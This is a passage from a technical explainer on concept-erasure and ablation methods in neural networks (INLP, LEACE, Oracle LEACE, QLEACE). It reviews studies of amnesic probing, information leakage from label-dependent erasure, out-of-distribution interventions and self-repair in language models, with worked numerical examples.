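|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | $+1$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
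| $(1, 0)$ | $-1$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $(-1, 0)$ | $+1$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $(-1, -1)$ |
| $(-1, -2)$ | $-1$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $(-1, -1)$ |
| Mean squared change | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The label equals $x_2 - x_1$, so INLP's first classifier uses the direction $(-1, 1)$. After that projection, a new classifier can still get three of the four labels right from what remains, so INLP removes the remaining direction too. This destroys $x_1$, which carried no information about the label. The class means are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so mean projection sets $x_2$ to zero and keeps $x_1$. LEACE also keeps $x_1$, but replaces $x_2$ with its best estimate from $x_1$.

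Suppose a later layer computes $x_2 - x_1$ to get the label. After mean projection the result is $-x_1$, which is always $+1$ or $-1$ but is unrelated to the label, so it is wrong half the time. After LEACE the result is 0, halfway between the two labels. The mean squared error is 2 under mean projection and 1 under LEACE, the same ratio as between resample and mean ablation in the linear case. A newly trained probe couldn't detect this difference because it would fail equally after either edit.

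LEACE's neutral value also has a drawback, because it gives the activation $(1, 1)$, which, unlike $(1, 0)$, never occurs in normal runs. None of these methods restricts its output to activations that the network produces naturally.

### What the guarantee covers

Belrose and colleagues prove that the best constant guess has an expected loss at least as low as any linear predictor's if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so it can't beat a constant guess.

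Mean projection therefore gives the same guarantee for two classes, but LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change possible for an edit that is linear apart from a constant shift. An eraser that also uses each input's label can make an even smaller change.

The guarantee applies to convex losses such as cross-entropy, but not to accuracy, which isn't convex. Suppose one class has the values 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the other has −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies six of the eight values correctly.

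A bigger limitation is that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the concept. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe embeddings, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured 81.6% after mean projection. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may still use a concept that no linear probe can find.

Stronger erasure of a concept tends to remove more of the other information in a representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) compares three nonlinear erasers on representations of short biographies. The erasers cut the accuracy of a nonlinear gender classifier from 99.4% to between 54% and 59%, but accuracy at predicting profession also fell, from 80.0% to between 51.4% and 65.5%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because gender and profession are correlated.

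Finally, the smallest change on average isn't always safe. LEACE can make a vector longer, as when it turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$. When Belrose and colleagues applied it throughout a network, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a centred vector.

### What the extra projections do

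INLP's additional rounds change much that is unrelated to the concept. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words after gender erasure. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and INLP changed 43.

Some of these side effects looked like benefits. After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human judgments on a standard test rose from 0.373 to 0.489. This improvement seems to come from having fewer dimensions, and not, as one explanation had it, from removing a large gender component that didn't match human judgments. Most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could already barely detect gender. Mean projection alone reached only 0.385, but following it with 34 random projections gave an average of 0.478.

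### Amnesic probing and its controls

A linear probe can show that an activation contains a concept but not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing the concept and measuring how much the model's performance drops. They applied INLP to the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and passed the edited activations to its word-prediction layer. In their main experiment, the words to be predicted were visible in the input, so BERT was right 94.12% of the time before erasure.

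One of the two controls is the usual comparison with removing an equal number of random directions. An erasure passes only if it does more damage than removing the random directions does.

In the other control, the researchers restore the correct ("gold") label by attaching a vector for it to each edited activation, then fine-tune the prediction layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure must have removed something besides the label. If accuracy does recover, that is weaker evidence that the erasure removed only the label, because fine-tuning may compensate for other losses. Even without any erasure, fine-tuning with the labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

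Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses part-of-speech tags and dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word. Erasing this information did more harm than removing random directions in every case.

### How the conclusions changed

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with three erasure methods. Each cell in the table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasing the concept, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

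| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part-of-speech tags | Coarse part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 7.05% / 12.31% | 12.31% / 56.47% | 61.92% / 89.65% |
| INLP, rerun | 8.74% / 4.67% | 14.60% / 4.86% | 72.95% / 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 86.87% / 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 70.96% / 94.01% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

In the rerun, removing random directions did more damage than using INLP to erase dependency labels or fine part-of-speech tags, so neither drop in performance can be attributed to removing the concept. Only the coarse part-of-speech tags still passed this control.

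For the fine tags, the reversal came almost entirely from the control. Accuracy after INLP barely changed between the two studies, but accuracy after random removal fell from 56.47% to 4.86%. INLP needed more rounds in the second study, so the control removed 765 directions instead of 585. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. Whether BERT appeared to use these tags therefore depended on how many rounds INLP ran.

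The control wasn't really equal in size either. INLP used 779 directions for dependency labels, but BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions almost certainly leaves nothing. The remaining 4.67% is probably what BERT scores by guessing the same word every time. Elazar and colleagues got exactly 4.67% in a related test where they say the erasure had removed all information.

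INLP's 779 directions overlapped, so removing them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test activations by 629, from 739 to 110. INLP therefore left more intact than the control did. The comparison is uninformative when the edit removes nearly everything, so the failed control doesn't rule out that BERT uses dependency labels.

Mean projection and LEACE each removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three concepts. Removing that many random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so both methods passed the control every time. Their results support the original conclusion that BERT uses these concepts, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 points in the original study, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. With the newer methods, erasing fine part-of-speech tags has the largest effect, rather than erasing dependency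 labels as in the original study.

Restoring the gold dependency labels after erasure brought accuracy back to 87.06% for INLP, compared with 96.75% for mean projection and 96.58% for LEACE. INLP had evidently removed other information that BERT needed.

Even the smaller drops may be too large. A linear probe predicted dependency labels equally well after mean projection and after LEACE (14.33%), but mean projection harmed word prediction twice as much. About half of its effect therefore probably comes from something other than the loss of linearly readable labels. That half could come from false signals like the $-x_1$ above, or from setting coordinates to zero instead of their mean.

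These methods also pass the random control more easily, because the control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the edit. The average cosine similarity between original and edited activations, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.83 after mean projection but 0.97 after the matching random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't match the sizes of the edits, although Khan and colleagues did so for emotion directions.

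### Why a probe removes more than its concept

INLP assumes that a classifier trained to predict a concept will use only the concept's own features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this assumption can fail even when those features predict the label perfectly. It can fail because many classifiers maximise their margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, and using a correlated feature can increase that margin.

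For example, suppose an activation has a profession coordinate $p$ and a gender coordinate $g$. The examples $(p, g)$ with one gender label are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and those with the other are $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$. The sign of $g$ alone classifies every example correctly, with a margin of 1. The sign of $p + g$ does too, but with a margin of about 1.41, so training favours a classifier that uses $p + g$.

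Projecting out this direction changes the profession coordinate from $p$ to $(p - g)/2$. Suppose the model has a profession classifier that uses only the sign of $p$, so it ignores gender. On the activation $(1, 2)$, the classifier now receives −0.5 instead of 1 and gives the opposite answer, because its input now depends on gender. Later rounds can't undo this mixing, and each one shrinks the activation further.

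Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers that didn't use the concept, because they had trained each one on data where the concept never varied. So INLP should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier's task was to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words, which are more common in contradictions. Whenever the task labels and concept labels were correlated, INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that it relied on negation words.

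Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the researchers could change the concept directly in the text. When accuracy first dropped, changing the concept moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure.

LEACE doesn't train a probe, but it can't avoid this problem either. Suppose profession $p$ and gender $g$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and agree in 80% of examples. The average of $p$ is then 0.6 for one gender and −0.6 for the other, and LEACE makes these averages equal by changing $(p, g)$ to $(p - 0.6g,\ 0)$. When $p = 1$, the profession classifier now receives 0.4 or 1.6, depending on gender. Its answer stays the same, but its confidence now depends on gender, which it didn't before. LEACE equalizes the class means in the labelled data, so it removes whatever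 covaries with the label there, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that all the leading methods it tested had a similar trade-off between removing a concept completely and leaving everything else unchanged. Interventions that switched the concept to a different value were more complete and reliable than those that removed it. But switching a concept's value, like resample ablation, gives later layers false information.

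### Which layer, and how much

Belrose and colleagues also reran amnesic probing on BERT, erasing part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags readable at better than chance, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, so the two methods lead to different conclusions about where the model depends on part of speech.

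Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 when the words were visible, although they used INLP. They subtracted the effect of random removal at each layer, which may have cancelled some of the collateral damage.

Belrose and colleagues then erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven larger language models, fitting each layer's eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had changed. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that also prevents linear prediction of the label. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte of text for three of the models.

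| | LLaMA-7B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.44 | 4.17 |
| Predicting from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Both erasers remove all linearly readable information about part of speech, so the paper attributes SAL's higher loss to damage to other information. An experimenter who used only SAL would overestimate how much these models depend on part of speech.

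The bottom row suggests that LEACE can overestimate it too. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66 on the Pythia data. After LEACE, Pythia-6.9B scores 3.57, and the 160M and 12B versions also do worse than the frequency baseline. Losing part-of-speech information, or even all information about the context, can't by itself make a model worse than that baseline. At least some of the loss must come from later layers responding badly to the edited activations.

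## Can erasing a concept make it easier to recover?

INLP, mean projection and LEACE need labels only to fit the eraser. An eraser that also uses the label of each input it edits can make a smaller change, but it can add Shannon information about the concept it is meant to remove.

### An eraser that uses the label

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, derived an eraser of this kind in a blog post and called it Oracle LEACE. Let $X$ be the activation and $Z$ the label, written as a vector with one entry per class. As with LEACE, the aim is the smallest mean squared change that leaves no covariance between $X$ and $Z$, which is equivalent to giving every class the same mean activation.

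The derivation runs a regression in the unusual direction, predicting the activation from the label. The best linear prediction is

$$\hat X = \mathbb{E}[X] + \Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])$$

Here $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between activation and label, $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ holds those within the label, and $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which also works for matrices without an ordinary inverse. The residual $X - \hat X$ is uncorrelated with the label. Adding the mean back gives Oracle LEACE:

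$$X' = X + \Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(\mathbb{E}[Z] - Z)$$

To check that no smaller edit works, let $X''$ be any other edited activation that is uncorrelated with $Z$. Then $X'' - X'$ is also uncorrelated with $Z$, while $X' - X$ is a linear function of $Z$ with mean zero. The cross term therefore vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X'' - X\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|X'' - X'\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|X' - X\|^2$$

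The left side is smallest when $X'' = X'$.

With two classes, $Z$ can be a single number, 0 or 1. If $\delta$ is the mean of class 1 minus the mean of class 0, the formula becomes $X' = X + (P(Z=1) - Z)\,\delta$. When the classes are equally common, this adds $\delta/2$ to every activation in class 0 and subtracts $\delta/2$ from every activation in class 1.

### How equal means can give the class away

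Suppose two classes are equally common and the activation is a single number, either 0 or 1. It is 1 half the time in class 0 and three quarters of the time in class 1. The class means are therefore 0.5 and 0.75, so Oracle LEACE adds 0.125 to each activation in class 0 and subtracts 0.125 from each one in class 1.

| Class | $X$ | Share of the class | After Oracle LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
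| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

Both classes now have a mean of 0.625, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on a convex loss. But the two classes no longer share any value, so the edited activation carries the full 1 bit of information about the class, up from about 0.05 bits in the original. Even the accuracy of a single threshold improves, from 62.5% with the best threshold on $X$ to 75% with a threshold at 1 on the edited values.

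Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the concept because its edit depends only on the activation. Inputs from different classes that share an activation before the edit still share one afterwards. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) assumes this kind of eraser, so the data processing inequality applies. The inequality doesn't apply to Oracle LEACE, whose edit also uses the label.

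This safety requires LEACE to make a larger edit. In the one-number example, it has to replace every activation with the mean, which makes its mean squared change 15 times as large as Oracle LEACE's.

An edit that uses the label doesn't always leak information about it. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the two classes differ only in their means, and shifting the means to match makes the distributions identical. In that case, Oracle LEACE removes all information about the label.

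### The same leak in medical statistics

Researchers who train a model to predict a diagnosis often want to exclude the influence of another variable, such as age. A standard method is to regress each feature on that variable and keep the residuals. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested the extreme case where that variable is the prediction target itself. Regressing out the target this way is the same as Oracle LEACE, apart from a constant shift.

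One test used bank records to predict whether a customer would open a deposit account. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 on the original features to 0.98 after the removal, although the edited features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

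To test whether such a gain could come from a signal already in the features, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature before the edit, which destroyed any real relationship with the target. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features and 0.99 after the target was "removed" from them, so the edit must have supplied the signal.

Even a small edit can cause the leak. In a simulation with a binary feature, exactly balanced classes produced no leak. Swapping two values upset the balance, and the score after removal rose to 1.00, compared with 0.52 without removal. As in the table above, any small shift splits two shared values into four distinct ones, which a decision tree can separate however close together they are.

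Continuous features leaked when their distributions were skewed but not when they were normal. Logistic regression, a linear method, performed worse after the removal, as intended.

The erased variable doesn't have to be the prediction target. In a study that used speech to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, removing a depression score raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.91. When Hamdan and colleagues shuffled the speech features before removing the score, the model still reached 0.84. Depression and the diagnosis had a correlation of 0.61, so information about one helped predict the other.

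### Matching the spread as well as the mean

When classes have equal means, a classifier can still use differences in their spread. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) therefore derives QLEACE, which also gives every class the same covariance matrix. Quadratic classifiers then can't beat a constant guess on a convex loss either.

For a single number, QLEACE subtracts the class mean, rescales the result to the average of the classes' standard deviations, and adds the overall mean. Both the shift and the scale depend on the label. In the worked example, class 0 ends up at 0.16 and 1.09 and class 1 at −0.18 and 0.89, so the class can still be recovered perfectly from the value.

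Quirke and Belrose describe how erasing a concept can also make it easier to recover from images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so all images lie inside one box in a high-dimensional space. QLEACE stretches and shifts this box differently for each class, and a flexible enough network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes.

Quirke and Belrose were studying learning rather than ablation. They wanted to know how well networks learn without simple statistics such as class means, which networks tend to learn first. They erased the class label from three sets of images (CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and the house numbers of SVHN) and trained classifiers from scratch on the edited images. They measured the final loss and the description length, which is the area under the curve of validation loss against the amount of training data. A lower description length means the data are easier to learn from.

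LEACE made learning harder for every kind of network. Two modern image classifiers, Swin V2 and ConvNeXt V2, at first did even worse on CIFAR-10 with QLEACE than with LEACE. After about 16 passes through the training data, their loss suddenly dropped and ended lower than that of the same networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring.

According to the paper's abstract, QLEACE consistently slows learning in simpler feedforward networks. But on CIFARNet, it backfired in all the MLPs with two or three layers, so less sophisticated architectures can also use the leak.

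The next table gives description lengths for a version of CIFAR-10 in which every pixel has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |

For ConvNeXt, erasing the label cut the description length by two thirds. For Swin, the description length rose even though the erasure backfired. Quirke and Belrose attribute the rise to the long early phase of high loss.

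### Easier to learn without added information

ALF-QLEACE is an approximate version of QLEACE that doesn't use the label of the image it edits. It first applies LEACE, then repeatedly finds the class whose covariance differs most from the average and projects out the direction in which the difference is largest. Every image goes through the same transformation, so the data processing inequality holds, but some differences in covariance between classes remain.

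Still, ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE did, even though it applies LEACE first and then removes more. In the table, ConvNeXt learned slightly faster on images edited with ALF-QLEACE than on unedited ones. This is consistent with the inequality, because description length measures how usable the information is, not how much there is.

Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions helps training by partly normalising the data. If so, the advantage over LEACE should disappear once the pixels are normalised. In the table, it disappears for the MLP and LeNet but not for ConvNeXt, and the result for Swin is too uncertain to tell. Quirke and Belrose describe the test as ambiguous.

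A second approximate method adjusts the images directly by gradient descent until the classes have nearly the same means and covariances. Both approximate methods avoid injecting information, according to the abstract, but only ALF-QLEACE is guaranteed to. How the gradient method moves each image depends on the image's class, so it could in principle add class information, although it didn't make the classes easier to recover in these experiments.

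### Chest tubes in X-ray embeddings

In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) proposed label-dependent erasure for medical use. They regress the embeddings of chest X-rays on the patients' age, sex and race and keep the residuals, so the method also requires these attributes for every new patient. For one model, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. But the classifier was linear, and the regression makes the class means equal, so a score near chance was almost inevitable.

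*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method against a small neural network. The attribute to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The network had to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The table gives the network's AUROC for embeddings from three image models.

| Image model | Unedited | Weber and colleagues' method | LEACE |
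|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 | 0.771 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.723 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 | 0.731 |

The label-dependent method made the tube easier to detect, while LEACE made it harder. He and colleagues ran this analysis after their main experiment and on a single attribute. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of each method's effect was the same in all three cases.

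They attribute the increase to the strong association between tubes and pneumothorax. In their data, about 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this coordinate carries no information about the tube. But its average is 0.77 higher for images with a tube, and the edit removes that difference by shifting the two groups relative to each other. A pneumothorax patient now has a value of 0.29 with a tube and 1.06 without one, so the coordinate indicates whether a tube is present.

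### Does a frozen network pick up the trace?

In preliminary experiments by EleutherAI, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited with Oracle LEACE often extracted the erased concept better than networks trained on the original data. The group advises against training on such data, but suspects the method is useful for removing a concept from the activations of a frozen model, because the model can't adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

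This is a reasonable defence for ablation, which normally leaves the weights unchanged. Later layers would not have been trained to treat 0.875 and 1.125 as different classes. Frozen layers can also miss information that a newly trained classifier finds easily. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) shows this in image models with classes deleted from their features. After an existing projection method deleted one CIFAR-100 class, the model's own output layer recognised none of that class's test images, but a newly trained linear classifier recognised 75% of them.

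But although a frozen network can't learn the trace, the trace can still change what the network computes. Suppose a frozen classifier diagnoses a pneumothorax whenever the coordinate in the X-ray example is above 0.5. Before the edit, its diagnoses are always right and don't depend on whether the patient has a tube. Afterwards, it misses every pneumothorax patient with a tube, because their value has dropped to 0.29. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the erased concept, as in the tests of INLP by Kumar and colleagues.

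Cai and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell the edited features of deleted classes from the features of other classes. A network with two hidden layers had an average AUROC of 0.965 on unedited features, 0.947 after LEACE and 0.832 after QLEACE. Their method, which moves each feature onto the distribution of one specific remaining class, lowered it to 0.541. When they matched only the means of the target classes, a linear detector scored 0.546, close to chance, but the network with two hidden layers scored 0.738.

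These edits are detectable, but they didn't backfire, since the detector did best on the unedited features. New images have no labels in this setting, so the edit depends on the class the model predicts. That prediction is computed from the activation, so the data processing inequality still applies. An experimenter who wants a class-specific edit could also use predicted labels, and the edit then couldn't add information about the true class.

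## When does an unfamiliar internal state mislead the experimenter?

Nearly every ablation puts the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs, but this often doesn't mislead the experimenter. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily such states arise and ask which ones matter.

### How edits leave the normal range

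Suppose a component has two coordinates, and its activations on real inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. An experimenter builds a new activation by taking the first coordinate from one real activation and the second from another. If $u$ and $v$ are the positions of the two originals relative to the disc's centre, the new point is at $(u_1, v_2)$, and its squared distance from the centre is

$$u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

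Each term can be as large as $r^2$. With $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, the new point lies at distance $\sqrt{2}\,r$, outside the disc, although both original points are on its edge.

That is the worst case. If the two originals are random points spread evenly over the disc, only about 9.5% of swaps land outside it. But if real activations occur only on the disc's edge, almost every swap lands off the edge.

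Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that swaps are always safe only if the set of real activations contains every possible combination of its coordinates' values. Any combination can be built by starting from a real activation with the right first coordinate and copying in the other coordinates one at a time from real activations that have them. If no swap ever leaves the set, the final combination must be in it too. A convex set with this property is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, which means that the coordinates vary independently, but neurons in the same layer rarely do.

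Grant and colleagues examined three kinds of edit to measure the problem in language models. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between two classes' average activations to make an activation from one class look like one from the other. The second replaces an activation with a version rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned directions. The third patches along directions trained with distributed alignment search (DAS).

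Grant and colleagues matched each edited activation with the real one it was supposed to imitate. They then measured how far each group was from a reference set of real activations, using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into the other. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the reference set than the matching real ones were. This measure counts every dimension equally, whether or not later layers use it, so it can't show that an edit is misleading. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that any of the methods is invalid.

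### Differences that later layers ignore

Let $\psi$ be the computation that follows the edit and $X$ a set of real activations. Grant and colleagues call a change $v$ harmless to many claims about $\psi$ if it belongs to the set

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

Suppose two neurons both equal $x$ on every input, and the next layer adds them to get $2x$. Adding 1 to one neuron and subtracting 1 from the other gives $(x+1,\ x-1)$. This state never occurs in normal runs, but the sum is still $2x$.

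Whether this edit misleads the experimenter depends on what they want to claim. It doesn't affect claims about what the two neurons contribute together, but it would invalidate a measurement of how much each contributes, because one share has gone up and the other down. An unfamiliar state can even be the purpose of the experiment, since the way to test whether later layers ignore a direction is to change it.

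### A neuron that no real input activates

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs. In their example, an activation with four coordinates feeds three neurons:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$n_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad n_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three neurons is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two real activations. Mean-difference patching from B to A adds $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$.

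| Activation | Origin | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | Class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | Class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | Class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | Class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

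The patch changes both answers to A, but the first changes only because of $n_3$, which is 0 on every real input. The experiment therefore looks like a success even though it doesn't show that the network normally recognises class A this way. The subspace patching illusion is a similar case, in which a patch activates a dormant neuron.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest blend of real class-A activations. The network's answer returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the unfamiliar state caused the original effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest blend is the class-A average, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. That activation never occurs either, and the network doesn't assign it to class A.

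A hidden pathway can also cause a change that the experimenter doesn't see. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number $c$ that comes from the context to the network. The scores are now $n_1 + n_2 + 0.5n_3$ for A, 0.25 for B and $n_3 + c - 1$ for C, with ties between A and B going to A. On real activations, C can't win unless $c$ is above 1.25. After the first patch in the table, it wins whenever $c$ is above 0.75. An experimenter who tests the patch only on prompts where $c$ is small would always get the intended answer and miss the change.

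One proposed test checks whether an edited activation's divergence from real activations is harmless. The experimenter projects the edited activation onto a flat surface fitted to nearby real activations of the target class, then adds the part that the projection removed, $v$, to many real activations. If the outputs barely change, the divergence counts as harmless.

In the original two-class network, $v$ for the first patch is $(0, 0, 0, -0.5)$, the part that activates $n_3$. Adding $v$ to any of the four real activations leaves its classification unchanged, so the patch passes if the experimenter compares only the predicted classes, but it fails if they compare the sums, which double for both class-A activations. Grant and colleagues warn that the test is approximate and may miss changes that appear only in other contexts. They have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful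 to a given claim.

### When later components compensate

These small networks are artificial. In trained language models, the best-studied response to ablation is self-repair, in which later components partly offset the loss. An early example came from indirect object identification (IOI), where ablating the name-copying heads had a weak effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's highest-scoring token when everything else stays fixed. They then resample-ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt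 later layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Two different responses to ablation can produce the same fall in a logit, so the size of the fall can't distinguish them. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit, and a later neuron normally subtracts 70% of whatever the head wrote. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which is a fair measure of the head's net contribution. Suppose instead that a backup head does nothing in normal runs but adds 0.7 when the first head is missing. The logit again falls by 0.3, even though the first head contributed the full 1 in the normal run.

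In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the analysis to individual heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Repair was common in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

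Some of this repair came from neurons that normally subtract what a head has written. A few neurons accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

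### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda also found repair after ablating heads in the last attention layer of models where only the final normalisation follows. Let $S$ be the number that normalisation divides the residual stream by in the normal run, and $S'$ the number after ablation. The correct token's logit then changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

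where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S/S'$ is above 1 and everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02, and ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's effect.

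Rushing and Nanda calculated that normalisation made up for about 30% of the direct effect, averaged over many heads, though they sometimes describe this as 30% of the repair. For each head, they used only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, and they limited each token's figure to between 0% and 100%. Without these steps the averages were too extreme to interpret, so they treat the 30% as a rough indication.

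The replacement value affects this kind of repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 90.7% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 98.8% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another, zeroing sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping. For at least one GPT-2 small head, however, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts. Where the methods do differ, two experimenters can get different results for the same head partly because their replacements cause different amounts of repair.

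### Is repair a normal function or a reaction?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might come from dropout, since removing random activations during training could favor networks with spare components. But the model in McGrath and colleagues' study was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate, without direct evidence, that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would also favor spares.

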